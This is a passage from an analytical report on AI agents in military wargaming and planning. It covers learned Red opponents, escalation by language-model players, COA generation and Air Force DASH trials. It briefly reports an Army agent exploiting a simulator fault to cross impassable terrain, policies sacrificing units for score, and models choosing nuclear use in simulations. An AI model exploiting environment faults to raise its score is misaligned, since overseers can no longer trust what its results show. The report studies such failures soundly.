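An agent that adjusts its plan when Blue's carrier turns north is adapting within a game, and the announcement promises at least that. An agent can also adapt to one person's habits, as Strategy Robot's software for exploiting opponents is meant to do. Adapting to a person's habits makes Red more dangerous but also easier to exploit. In the river-crossing example, a Red that learns to guard the ford against an officer who always goes there does much better than an equilibrium Red. But if the officer notices and switches to the bridge, Blue gets across 90% of the time.

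Four months is long enough for players to look for such weaknesses, and they will also have a review tool that lets them question a language model about their games. The agent's monthly win rate would therefore be the most informative result. If it starts high and then falls, that would suggest players had found weaknesses and shared them. The organisers should also have players take both sides of each scenario, as the Commandant's Cup does with its human pairs. Otherwise a high win rate may only mean that the scenario favours Red.

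Even if the agent won every game, it might not be a realistic opponent. The announcement promises "a highly trained adversary" that will try to outmanoeuvre the players, but not one that fights like a particular country's navy.

### Language models as Red

A language-model agent needs no practice games, so a staff can describe the scenario in words and have an opponent the same afternoon. The agent can also offer a ceasefire, threaten an ally or explain its decision afterwards, which an infantry policy with seven possible actions cannot do. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an agent at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that works from documents. Its input can hold 128,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 95,000 words, and contains the full exercise scenario, joint doctrine, "battle books" on the enemy and probability tables for missile attacks.

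These agents are worse at following a simulation's rules than at telling a plausible story. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre tried language models in every role of a wargame on 28 November 2025. *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the Centre's report, says that when the models played a whole game alone, the narrative held together but they made critical procedural errors. In a second phase, the models worked with people and explained the rules well but applied them less accurately. They followed the rules significantly better once the staff rewrote the rules in a structured format.

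Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports on a German project that simulated fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels about 5,000 times. Tactics from language models usually lost to tactics from specialised AI agents, probably because the specialised agents had learned what works in that simulation, including its quirks, while the language models had only general knowledge of naval warfare. A weaker Red might still be more realistic, since real commanders have not fought the same battle thousands of times either.

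It is less clear whether a written persona makes a language model realistic. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave models the backgrounds of simulated players and found that even extreme traits, such as "pacifist" or "aggressive sociopath", made no significant difference to the decisions. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so a sponsor should repeat the test with the model on offer. The test is easy to run. The sponsor can play the same crisis a hundred times with a cautious commander and a hundred with a reckless one, and see whether the decisions differ. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that personas would be enough even if they worked, because people behave more strangely than a model of typical human decisions allows.

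### How language-model players escalate

People worried that computers could contribute to escalation before language models existed. Emery showed in 2021 that computer-assisted wargaming could lead to more rational play but also to more nuclear use, and suggested that machines lack the moral values and empathy that restrain people.

Lamparth and colleagues made the most careful comparison of models with people. They recruited 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, to advise the US president in a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the teams set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they chose a response after the weapon misfired and killed or injured Chinese militiamen. The models simulated teams of six playing the same game, 80 times for each configuration.

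Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched the experts on eight. These are loose matches, because with so few human teams, a gap of 20 percentage points on an action that half of them chose would not be statistically significant. In the first move, the models tended to escalate more than the experts. GPT-3.5 leaned towards letting the weapon fire automatically, and GPT-4 towards letting it only pick targets. There was no clear pattern in the second move. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often than GPT-4 did, by 23 percentage points. The simulated team members hardly ever argued, which the researchers called a "farcical harmony".

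Another study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), let models answer in their own words and found their decisions inconsistent. A sponsor should therefore treat one game against a language-model Red as one sample from a wide range of possible outcomes, and ask how much the results vary across repeated games.

The work of 2026 disagrees about the cause. In simulations by Kenneth Payne, language models used tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected something similar when they set two nuclear-armed states against each other over a border. They ran three versions, a few times each:

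| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Both sides set their own aims | No war, though there were nuclear demonstrations |
| Red also received new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red received an explicit aim, to settle the dispute on its terms | Nuclear use |

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the text that language models learn from, which they say is full of coercion and deterrence theory and has few examples of restraint. League and Dawson suspect the objectives given to the players, but say their runs cannot settle the matter because their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the players had no set goals, and they wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu.

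Their experiment was small, but it rules out a 95% rate of nuclear use in their first version, because at that rate the chance of seeing none in three runs would be about one in 8,000. So a game's design, or the model that plays it, can change the result greatly. Finding out which feature matters would take four versions, one for each combination of set goals or none and a menu or none, with perhaps 50 runs of each on the same model. That would be a modest undertaking with language models, though a very large one with human players.

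Besides nuclear use, a sponsor could count how often any Red, trained or not, chooses civilian targets or targets with both civilian and military uses. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) proposes these counts, among other measures drawn from the law of war, for models making choices over several turns of a simulated conflict.

The cause of escalation is easier to find in an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because it lies mostly in the reward. Suppose a province is worth 100 points and a nuclear strike raises Red's chance of taking it from 40% to 70%, an expected gain of 30 points. If the designer sets the penalty for a strike at 25 points, a fully trained Red will strike, and at 35 it will not. Such a game cannot show whether a real government would use nuclear weapons, because the designer's choice of penalty determines whether Red does. A sponsor who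 wants Red to face that decision can let the agent command the conventional forces and give a human player sole authority over the nuclear ones.

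## Using agents to generate and analyse courses of action

A learned Red agent that gives officers a hard game can also test their plans before anyone carries them out. Staffs can play a plan against it many times, or they can train a Blue agent on the mission and take candidate courses of action (COAs) from its play. Both uses belong in the wargame step of military planning, which units seldom practise.

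### Reading a plan off an agent's play

Suppose a Blue agent trains on a river crossing and then plays 1,000 more games. An analyst groups these games by features that officers would recognise, such as where the main force crossed and what the reserve did. In 620 games, one company shows itself at the ford and the main force then crosses at the bridge. In 240, everyone crosses at the ford, and the other 140 follow no clear pattern. The two large groups are candidate COAs, but so far each is only a list of moves.

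| What the record of play shows | What the staff has to add |
|---|---|
| B Company moves to the ford at 04:10 and stops | Intent: to draw Red's reserve away from the bridge |
| Several hundred separate moves | Phases: the feint, the crossing, the advance on the town |
| The main force sets off soon after Red's reserve moves | Timing: the event that starts the crossing, who reports it, and the latest hour to wait for it |
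| Nothing | Reasons: why this plan should work, and what would make the commander abandon it |

The agent can manage without these additions because one network moves every unit, so no company has to know what the others are trying to do. A human company commander does. If the ford is undefended, a commander who knows the company is a decoy will probably stay, but one who has only a map reference may cross and get cut off.

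The reasons for an agent's plan are the hardest part to supply, because an officer can't read them from the network. The staff can guess at a reason and test it by changing the plan. If Blue succeeds in 64% of games with the feint and 41% without it, the feint matters. If Blue still succeeds in 63% without it, the company making the feint at the ford can be used elsewhere. A language model can write an explanation in seconds, but the staff still need the test because the explanation can be just as persuasive when it is wrong.

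A written plan is also less flexible than the policy it came from. Some of the agent's 64% success rate may come from switching from the bridge to the ford whenever a drone spots Red's tanks. The staff can write that switch into the plan as a branch, then play the written plan again with simple scripted units in place of the agent. A large drop in the success rate would mean the staff has left out something important, or the agent was reacting faster than any headquarters could.

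Staffs need several different plans, but training pushes an agent towards a single best one. Developers can get alternatives by training a second agent that may not use a particular bridge, for example, or a third with a heavier penalty for losses. The commander can then compare the first two agents' scores to see how much depends on the bridge.

Researchers were automating parts of this work long before deep reinforcement learning. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* describes CADET, a 1990s Army project that tried to turn a rough sketch of a battle into a synchronisation matrix, a table of what each unit does and when. DARPA's RAID project in the early 2000s aimed to anticipate enemy plans and had most success with game-solving algorithms. These tools worked well when the problem was described precisely, but adding a new weapon or tactic took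 long and expensive manual work. A learning agent needs a less detailed description, though adding a new weapon still means changing the simulation and training the agent again.

Schwartz and colleagues (2020) used a genetic algorithm to improve the staff's own COA, an approach between generating a plan and analysing one. The COA was written as a list of tasks with start times. A genetic algorithm makes many slightly altered copies of a plan, keeps those that score best and combines them into new ones. The user could fix some tasks and set the earliest and latest start for others. The result needed less translation than an agent's moves because it had been a plan from the start.

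### Playing a staff's plan against a learned Red

To analyse a human plan, developers turn the plan and its branches into orders that simulated Blue units can follow. They train a Red agent against those orders, freeze it, and run the plan against it many times. The staff learns how often the plan succeeds, what losses Blue takes, and at what point the plan usually starts to fail.

The result depends on how Blue's units behave when something unexpected happens. If they follow orders rigidly, Red will learn to exploit this, even though real battalion commanders would adapt. If a learned Blue agent carries out the plan, it may make a poor plan succeed through skill that no battalion has. Whichever method the developers choose, they should use it for every plan they compare.

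The result of testing a plan against a Red agent also depends on what Red knows. A Red agent that has met the same plan in 10,000 training games in effect knows Blue's orders in advance. That is a fair test if the staff fears a leak, but it is too harsh on a plan that relies on surprise. Training Red against several plans, without telling it which one it faces, better represents an enemy that has only its own reconnaissance.

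Losey reported that the Air Force plans to use the same tools for Blue and Red, which saves effort. But if the same language model drafts Blue's plan and Red's reply, an option missing from its training text will be missing on both sides, and Blue's plan will look safer than it is. A Red agent trained in the simulation is less likely to miss the same options.

### Two plans and four Red responses

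The numbers in this example are invented. A Blue staff has two plans for crossing the river, either by force at the bridge in daylight (plan A) or upstream at night on a pontoon bridge (plan B). The staff identifies three possible Red actions and plays each plan against each action many times. A positive score is good for Blue.

| Red's response | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws to a second line | 70 | 25 |
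| Counterattacks the bridgehead | −20 | 15 |
| Holds the far bank | 25 | 20 |
| Average | 25 | 20 |
| Worst case | −20 | 15 |

Plan A has the better average, but plan B has the better worst case, so a cautious commander would choose B. The average treats the three responses as equally likely, and a modest change in those probabilities reverses the ranking. If the staff thinks a counterattack is more than about 42% likely, with the rest split evenly between the other two responses, plan B has the better average as well. Comparing worst cases requires no probabilities, but it assumes that Red will find the most damaging response and be able to carry it out.

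The staff then trains a Red agent against both plans, and the agent finds a fourth response, which is to let the leading companies cross and shell the crossing behind them. The permanent bridge survives most of the shelling, so plan A scores 10, but the pontoon bridge sinks and plan B scores −30. Plan A now has the better worst case, −20 against −30 for plan B. It also has the better average over all four responses, 21 against 7.5.

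The commander need not choose plan A on that evidence, because the staff now knows why plan B fails and may be able to fix it with a second pontoon bridge or guns that can reach Red's artillery. The staff would then train Red again on the revised plan, since Red may find another way to defeat it. The fourth response may also come from an error in the simulator, such as shells hitting a narrow bridge at night more often than they should, so someone has to check it before the staff revises the plan.

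A longer search by Red can only lower the worst result found for a plan. If Red trains for a week against plan B and a day against plan A, B will tend to look worse even if the plans are equally sound. Each plan should therefore face the same amount of Red training.

In the example, plan A's score also depends on what Red knows. If Red knows that Blue has chosen plan A, it counterattacks and the plan scores −20. If Red must commit before it can tell which plan Blue has chosen, and thinks the plans equally likely, its best choice is to prepare to shell the crossing, and plan A scores 10. Keeping the plan secret is therefore worth 30 points to Blue.

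### How many runs a comparison needs

Each score in the table is an average over many simulated battles, and luck makes individual battles vary. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and the staff wants a gap of *d* points between two averages to equal two standard errors, the number of runs for each plan is

n = 2 × (2σ ÷ d)²

With a standard deviation of 200 points, the numbers come out as follows:

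| Gap between the plans | Runs needed for each plan |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 32 |
| 40 points | 200 |
| 20 points | 800 |
| 5 points | 12,800 |

Establishing the 40-point gap on the fourth response takes only 200 runs of each plan, while establishing the five-point difference between the first two averages takes 12,800. Even with 12,800 runs, the test would miss a real five-point difference about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below five as above it. To detect the difference four times in five, the staff would need about 25,000 runs of each plan. The 30 runs that command-post staff expect from OpSim, the Army's planning simulation, would reveal only gaps of about 100 points or more.

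Running each of the two plans 12,800 times means 25,600 battles. OpSim could finish them in about five minutes at its advertised speed. A thousand copies of a simulation that takes 2.4 hours per battle, running in parallel, would need about two and a half days.

Analysts can cut the number of runs by starting each pair of battles from the same random seed, so that if Red's radar breaks down in a battle under plan A, it also breaks down in the matching battle under plan B. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.75, 3,200 runs of each plan are enough instead of 12,800. The benefit shrinks as the two battles diverge, because the random numbers stop applying to the same events.

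More runs reduce only the uncertainty due to chance, and an error in the simulator could easily shift the gap between the two averages by more than five points. A staff would usually do better to treat the averages as tied and use the computing time to look for more Red responses.

### The Army's artificial commander

In 2021, researchers at the US Army's research laboratory reported on an "artificial commander", a Blue agent that learned to carry out a brigade-sized attack called TigerClaw. Blue has to cross a wadi (a dry river valley) with few crossing points, destroy the Red force and take ground on the far side. The team built the scenario in both a modified StarCraft II and OpSim.

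The StarCraft II agent earned 10 points when Blue crossed the wadi and 10 for each Red unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for a retreat or a Blue loss. It trained on 8,000 battles against a rule-based opponent. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* reports that in 100 test battles the agent scored slightly more than a human player and lost fewer units. The human played only ten battles, so the result shows little more than that the agent was competent.

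The OpSim agent trained on 212,000 battles in 44 hours, using 39 parallel workers. The researchers compared it with OpSim's own commander, which follows rules that military experts wrote from doctrine:

| Average over 100 test battles | Rule-based Blue commander | Learned Blue commander |
|---|---|---|
| Blue units lost | about 4 | 0.4 |
| Red units lost | 5.4 | 8.4 |

The learned commander attacked only with its tank companies and its infantry in Bradley fighting vehicles, and kept the more vulnerable units out of the fight. An officer could write this plan as a one-sentence COA. OpSim's reward counted damage and losses on both sides and each unit's distance from its goal, but it had no term for guarding the crossing or the flanks. Whether the plan is good depends on those omitted tasks, so a staff adopting it would have to decide whether the units held back should do them.

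The laboratory's researchers reported that in an early experiment the agent had found a fault that let tanks cross impassable terrain. They noted that people often notice such tricks only when they inspect the trained agent closely. The learned policies would also sacrifice units if that raised the final score, which a human commander might refuse to do. The researchers hoped that staffs would eventually use such agents to play several friendly COAs against several enemy ones.

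### RAND's studies of air mission planning

RAND tried something similar for aircraft in the 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which strike aircraft learned to exploit jammers and decoys. Training was inefficient and prone to "learning collapse", in which an improving agent suddenly loses its skill. PPO reduced the problem by limiting how much each update could change the network. Small changes to the reward could also alter the agents' behaviour in unexpected ways.

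Zhang and colleagues thought trained agents should cope fairly easily with changes in the number and position of aircraft and missile sites. Later results in Atlatl give reason to test this, since Black's learned managers beat the script on starting positions they had trained on but failed to generalise to new ones.

A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024), compared reinforcement learning with operations research, the older discipline of stating a problem exactly and computing the best answer. Both were used to route a group of aircraft through defended airspace. The learned agents typically did worse, but they were better at reacting when the situation changed, such as when a previously unknown missile battery appeared, because the optimised route solves only the original problem.

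Scholl and colleagues therefore recommended reinforcement learning for replanning. A learned agent can offer a new flight plan in seconds. It may not be the best plan, but it gives operators time to work out a better one by their usual methods. A staff that has two days to prepare a fixed route gains little from that speed. A sponsor who wants plans for a well-defined problem should ask the supplier to run an ordinary optimiser on it too.

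RAND's comparison concerned routes, so it provides little evidence about planning a brigade attack. Fighting an enemy who reacts is harder to state as an optimisation problem than choosing a route, so a learned agent could be more useful there.

### A language model against reinforcement learning

In *COA-GPT*, two members of the Army team (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) later tried to skip training altogether by giving OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the TigerClaw mission, the terrain, a list of units and short extracts from doctrine, and asking it for COAs. A second version used GPT-4's vision model and also received a picture of the map. The instructions required each COA to be feasible, acceptable in its risk, suited to the mission and clearly different from the others, and to give every Blue unit an order. Each order was either to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular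 enemy unit.

The researchers generated five courses of action (COAs) with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each one ten times in the StarCraft II battle. They compared the scores with those of a human expert and of trained agents from an earlier study. The best of those agents had learned from 112,000 simulated battles and one human demonstration, whereas COA-GPT generated COAs in seconds. Without any human feedback, the version that used only text beat all the trained agents on average. After two rounds of feedback, the best version scored 3.4% below the human expert.

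The speed is real, but several features of the test flattered the language model:

- Red held fixed positions at the crossings, apart from one aircraft unit on a set patrol. A plan that never changes can do well against an enemy that never reacts.
- The feedback contained much of the plan. The second message told the system to send the scout to one bridge and to split most of the other units into two groups, one for each of Red's artillery units.
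- StarCraft II is largely deterministic, so ten runs of the same plan give similar results, and the 50 battles for each version amount to little more than five independent plans.

COA-GPT also lost more Blue units than the trained agents or the human, while destroying about as many enemy units as the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit one order at the start, whereas the others could give new orders throughout the battle. It could still score well despite its losses because the scoring rule gave Blue 10 points for each unit that crossed and deducted 10 for each unit lost. A commander who cared more about losses might have ranked the methods differently.

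COA-GPT supplied a mission name, a strategy and a justification with every plan, which staff have to write themselves when they use a reinforcement-learning agent. However, the language model based the justification on its general knowledge, before anyone had simulated the plan. The single orders also had no phases or timings. Goecks and Waytowich listed adding a Red force that reacts as future work, and a learned Red would be one way to do this. Other researchers have since used language models to generate courses of action, as the related work in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes.

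### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning software with serving personnel in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams, mostly from private companies, spend about two weeks in Las Vegas writing tools. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try the tools in a simulated battle. Each experiment covers one part of an Air Force model that breaks command and control into 52 kinds of decision.

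| Experiment | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Deciding how to respond to events | seven times as fast with the tools | errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | about 70% valid for one supplier |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generating COAs | under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% valid for the best tool, against 48% for people |
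| MASH, May 2026 | Three tasks in sequence | five or six taskings in the time of one | analysis still under way that summer |

#### DASH 1 and DASH 2

In the first experiment, a staff of Americans and Canadians ran one scenario by hand and then a similar one with the new tools. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports that they produced three times as many valid solutions with the tools. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because everyone used the tools second.

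DASH 2 produced the largest numbers of solutions. Two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 for about 20 problems in an hour, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. That is about 300 per problem, and if 70% were valid, about 90 of them were not. No battle manager can check 300 options in the middle of a fight, so the validity of the software's few top-ranked options matters much more than the total. Each solution was a combination of weapons and supporting aircraft for a target, which is much smaller in scope than a plan for a campaign or even a brigade attack.

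Officials gave different accounts of the COAs' quality. The U.S. Department of War described the software's accuracy as on a par with people's, and said that correcting one algorithm would have raised one supplier's share of valid COAs from 70% to more than 90%. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project for the Space Force, told reporters that the machines' COAs "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle, which makes them harder for a tired officer to catch. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

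#### DASH 3

DASH 3 came closest to real COA generation. Seven teams built tools that proposed sequences of actions for problems such as a long-range strike or moving aircraft away from a damaged base, accounting for fuel, timing and risk. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives figures of 97% for the best tool and 48% for people. One participant called some results "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from.

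The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, for reasons Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and gave them an hour to work under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the event was unclassified, everyone worked with approximate data on unfamiliar systems. People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data beforehand so that its software could read them.

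The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, and picking the winner after the test inflates its score. If seven tools each had a true rate of 85% and each produced 30 COAs, the highest score among them would average about 93%. A buyer should ask for the winning tool's rate on a new set of problems.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. The 97% figure therefore does not establish that the tools had stopped making the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH 2.

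A high share of valid COAs also does not show how many would have beaten an enemy who responded. An evaluator can check that a strike has enough fuel and the right weapon without knowing whether Red would have moved the target. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that generating COAs is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

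#### Joining the steps together

In a May 2026 experiment called MASH, the Air Force linked three tools, each from a different team. The first identified what was happening, the second matched forces to it, and the third generated courses of action. An air battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* said a tasking that had taken 50 minutes to an hour now took a fraction of that.

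Chaining tools compounds their errors. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time, and a mistake in one spoils the result, the whole chain is right only 73% of the time. At 97% per step, the chain is right 91% of the time. The Air Force should publish the share of usable COAs at the end of the chain as well as the rate for each tool.

A further DASH in July 2026 moved towards problems with no perfect answer, where operators had to weigh trade-offs. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying the experimentation "focused on game theory" and would continue to do so. That suggests more attention to how an enemy would respond, though the article gives no plan counts or validity rates.

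#### What kind of software it was

The Air Force has kept most of the companies anonymous, so outsiders know little about how the tools work. Raft, which took part in a DASH event, describes its system as a mix of AI agents and language models. Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force* repeats the company's claim of 99% success in identifying and responding to hostile formations in under two seconds. Ohlund also mentioned watching for hallucinations, the confident errors that language models make, and said his team saw none in DASH 3.

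None of these accounts describes an agent that learned by playing the battle many times. Two weeks to write each tool would have left little time for such training in any realistic simulation. The DASH results are therefore evidence that software can produce usable options quickly, but they do not test the value of reinforcement learning for planning.

### Thunderforge and the 36% figure

Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, aims to give the staffs of major commands one system that automatically drafts plans and orders and wargames COAs. According to the unit's description, which Drinkall quotes, it combines large language models with "AI-driven simulations, and interactive agent-based wargaming". An agent-based simulation is made up of many separate actors, which need not have been trained by reinforcement learning.

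Scale AI, a contractor on the Thunderforge project, advertises a 36% saving in planning time. The figure appears in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for a company e-book that promises results from Thunderforge at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The page does not explain what the company measured or what it compared the result against.

The system could save time through faster typing, fewer meetings or less thorough wargaming, and only the last would worry a commander. An independent trial could give the same mission to two comparable staffs, one with the system and one without, and play both sets of plans against the same learned Red opponent for the same number of games. If the faster staff's plans performed as well as the slower staff's, the time saved would be a real gain.

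## How far military planning should rely on these agents

How much a staff should rely on an agent depends on the agent's job as well as its skill, because a weak Red agent wastes a day of training, while a weak planning agent can lead a staff to send a brigade to the wrong crossing. Wargamers have argued over such questions since the 1950s, with little evidence from real planning staffs on either side.

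### The case for reliance

Much of the case for relying on these agents is that they can play far more games than people can. James Moorhouse, a wargaming practitioner in Australia, writes in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) that human games are so expensive that "normally you get one or two runs with one group of players". Software can play the same scenario thousands of times, with different starting positions, enemy choices and dice rolls.

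Suppose a plan fails in the 5% of battles where fog grounds the drones on the same morning that Red moves its reserve. Two human games have about a 10% chance of including that failure, while a thousand simulated games will include it about 50 times. Moorhouse would use the simulated games to find the branches that matter, then hold a few well-designed human games on them.

Human players are also hard to compare with one another. League and Dawson point out that players bring different backgrounds, have good and bad days, and lean towards action because a game invites them to act. With an agent, a designer can hold the settings fixed and change one thing at a time.

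Black and Darken argue that planners have to use rules of thumb early to narrow the options, and that these rules don't scale to the number of contingencies in a large battle. They want a superhuman agent as an adviser, but "do not envision AI replacing human judgment or decision-making in the foreseeable future". They also argue that neglecting the technology is a substantial risk because rivals now have it too.

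The first argument holds provided the simulation is sound. The claim that agents find moves people miss has good support in board games such as Stratego. The support from combat simulations is weaker, because some of the surprising moves, such as tanks crossing impassable terrain, turned out to result from faults in the program.

The argument about rivals justifies building and testing agents but not trusting them, since China having an agent doesn't make Blue's any better. Relying on an agent could also help an enemy predict Blue's plans. League and Dawson, writing about language models, note that a state may be able to predict its adversary's decisions if it knows which model the adversary uses. An enemy who stole Blue's trained network could run it on the situation at the front and see which plans it tends to produce.

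### What a wargame is for

Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), of the US Naval War College, which has used wargames since 1887, defend the older practice in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*. They argue that a wargame explores how people decide under stress and with incomplete information, and that most of its value lies in what the players say to one another while they plan. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a "category error" to treat a wargame as an optimisation problem, a search for the best reply to each move. They are criticising games between language models, but the criticism applies even more to reinforcement learning, which is purely a method of optimisation.

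League and Dawson reply that wargames should study any decision-maker, because commanders will increasingly decide with the help of AI. That is a good reason to put agents in games beside people, but it doesn't make a game between two agents informative about people.

Whether using these agents is a category error depends on the question. A researcher will learn nothing from two trained networks about whether admirals become cautious after losing a carrier. But whether Red's artillery can sink a pontoon bridge is much closer to an optimisation problem, and a staff studying it needs an opponent that searches hard for the best reply.

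Even then, the staff loses practice by leaving the game to software. Real Life's *Command and Control* quotes a 1957 memo by R. D. Specht of RAND, who thought a game's value was that "the players are taught to consider carefully all their resources". He did not think it predicted the future or tested a war plan. Officers who only read in a report that the bridge is vulnerable haven't practised reacting when it goes down. A staff can get some of that practice by playing through the games that its plan lost.

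Compton and colleagues cite Admiral Chester Nimitz, who told the Naval War College after the Second World War that its games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. His recollection is not a controlled test, and the one failure matters as much as the successes, because years of play by able officers had missed an important tactic. A learned agent could have found it if the simulation had let aircraft dive into ships and the reward had penalised pilot losses only lightly. But a modeller who had never imagined the tactic would have had little reason to program the damage from a crash.

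Advocates of human wargames can't prove that the games lead to better plans, either. *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn't Ready*, by the US policy group ARI, reports that the department does no overall analysis of its wargames' effect and requires no standard reporting of their insights, costs or outcomes. ARI sees promise in AI aids for analysing courses of action, but argues that the bottleneck is the department's capacity to adopt them.

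### The Cold War precedent

#### Two games at RAND

In the mid-1950s two divisions of RAND built rival games about the Cold War. Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, reconstructs both from the archives. The mathematicians' game had fixed rules and a limited set of moves, and its players jointly managed nineteen countries. A table listed the percentages of capital, population and military strength lost in a hydrogen bomb attack. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, described a player as "something like an analogue computer" that turned stimuli into decisions.

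The social scientists let specialists play governments as they thought those governments would behave. Referees ruled on whether each move was feasible, and a "Committee on Nature" added events outside anyone's control, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. They played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. Players in the mathematicians' game used nuclear weapons several times, once in the opening moves.

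Emery thinks realism made the social scientists' players feel the weight of their decisions. That is plausible, but the games also differed in their players, length and rules, and Emery concedes that it is uncertain why the mathematicians were so ready to use nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues cite the article as evidence that replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use, but people played both games, so it doesn't show that. It does suggest that reducing a war to a short list of moves and a table of losses can change how people play, and a reinforcement-learning agent needs a list of moves and a score.

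#### Machines in the players' seats

The closer precedent is the automated wargame that RAND began developing in April 1980, after the Pentagon asked in 1979 for new ways to analyse nuclear strategy. In *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming*, Davis (1984) gives reasons for the work similar to Moorhouse's. Wargames were slow, expensive and narrow, and one game could not show what would have happened with a different person playing the president.

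RAND replaced each group in the game with a program it called an agent. Red Agent and Blue Agent made the superpowers' decisions, Scenario Agent decided for other countries, and Force Agent simulated the fighting. People could take back any of these roles. The first Red Agent, demonstrated in January 1981, described a situation by its position on fifteen scales, such as the location and level of the conflict. It then found the nearest match in a small stored set of situations and took the action its designers had prescribed for it.

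Davis called this Red Agent "essentially a black box". Scenario Agent instead followed rules in an English-like language that an analyst could read and change during a session. RAND chose readable rules for its later designs and listed transparent logic among the system's requirements. Levin and Builder (1982), in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, explain that people could debate the machine players' actions because the reasons for them were explicit and reproducible.

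The designers did not claim to know how Moscow would behave. Davis and Winnefeld (1983), in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, describe alternative Soviet leaderships called Ivan 1 and Ivan 2, and American ones called Sam 1 and Sam 2. Each could make realistic mistakes, such as planning against a wrong model of its opponent. RAND expected the finished system to test war plans under many assumptions, but Davis and Winnefeld said that it "should not really be characterized as 'war gaming'", because its purpose was analysis.

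RAND's Ivan was transparent, but it could do only what an expert had thought of. A trained network can come up with an attack that no expert wrote down, but it cannot provide the rule that led to it. The early reports describe a system still in development, so they provide little evidence on whether automation improved any war plan. Bennett and Davis (1984), in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, found it very challenging to learn how to combine people and machines.

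### Results that look more exact than they are

Compton and colleagues warn that charts and probabilities make a model seem scientifically authoritative. Players can dispute an umpire's reasons for ruling that a carrier has survived a missile attack, but they often accept the same ruling from a model, even though the assumptions behind it may be buried deep in the code.

More simulated battles make this worse. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of success, but an error in the simulated missile raises the figure to 60%:

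| Battles simulated | Margin of error due to luck | Typical distance from the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | 13 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 10 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.3 points | 10 points |

A briefing slide would normally show only the middle column. League and Dawson make the same point about language models, since running a biased model a thousand times precisely measures its bias.

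Umpires depend on uncertain estimates too. At the Naval War College, experts meet to agree on probabilities for common engagements, and umpires look them up during games. An analyst can change such an estimate in a simulation and rerun the battles, which is much harder to do with an umpire's intuition. Staffs should therefore report the range of results across plausible weapon and sensor values, and include the margin of error due to chance only alongside that range.

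Compton and colleagues base their claim that players defer more to a model than to an umpire on professional experience, and they report no experiment. Organisers could easily test the claim by giving two groups of players the same rulings, attributing them to a model in one room and to an umpire in the other, and counting the challenges.

### Advice without reasons

A network's recommendation to cross at the ford comes without a reason. Staffs can partly work out the reason by removing pieces of the plan and replaying it, and by having developers fit a short list of readable rules to the agent's moves. If the rules match the agent on 95% of decisions and disagreements fall at random, they will match it through a whole 48-decision game only about 9% of the time. But if the rules win nearly as often as the network, the staff can use them instead and have an opponent whose decisions it can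 understand.

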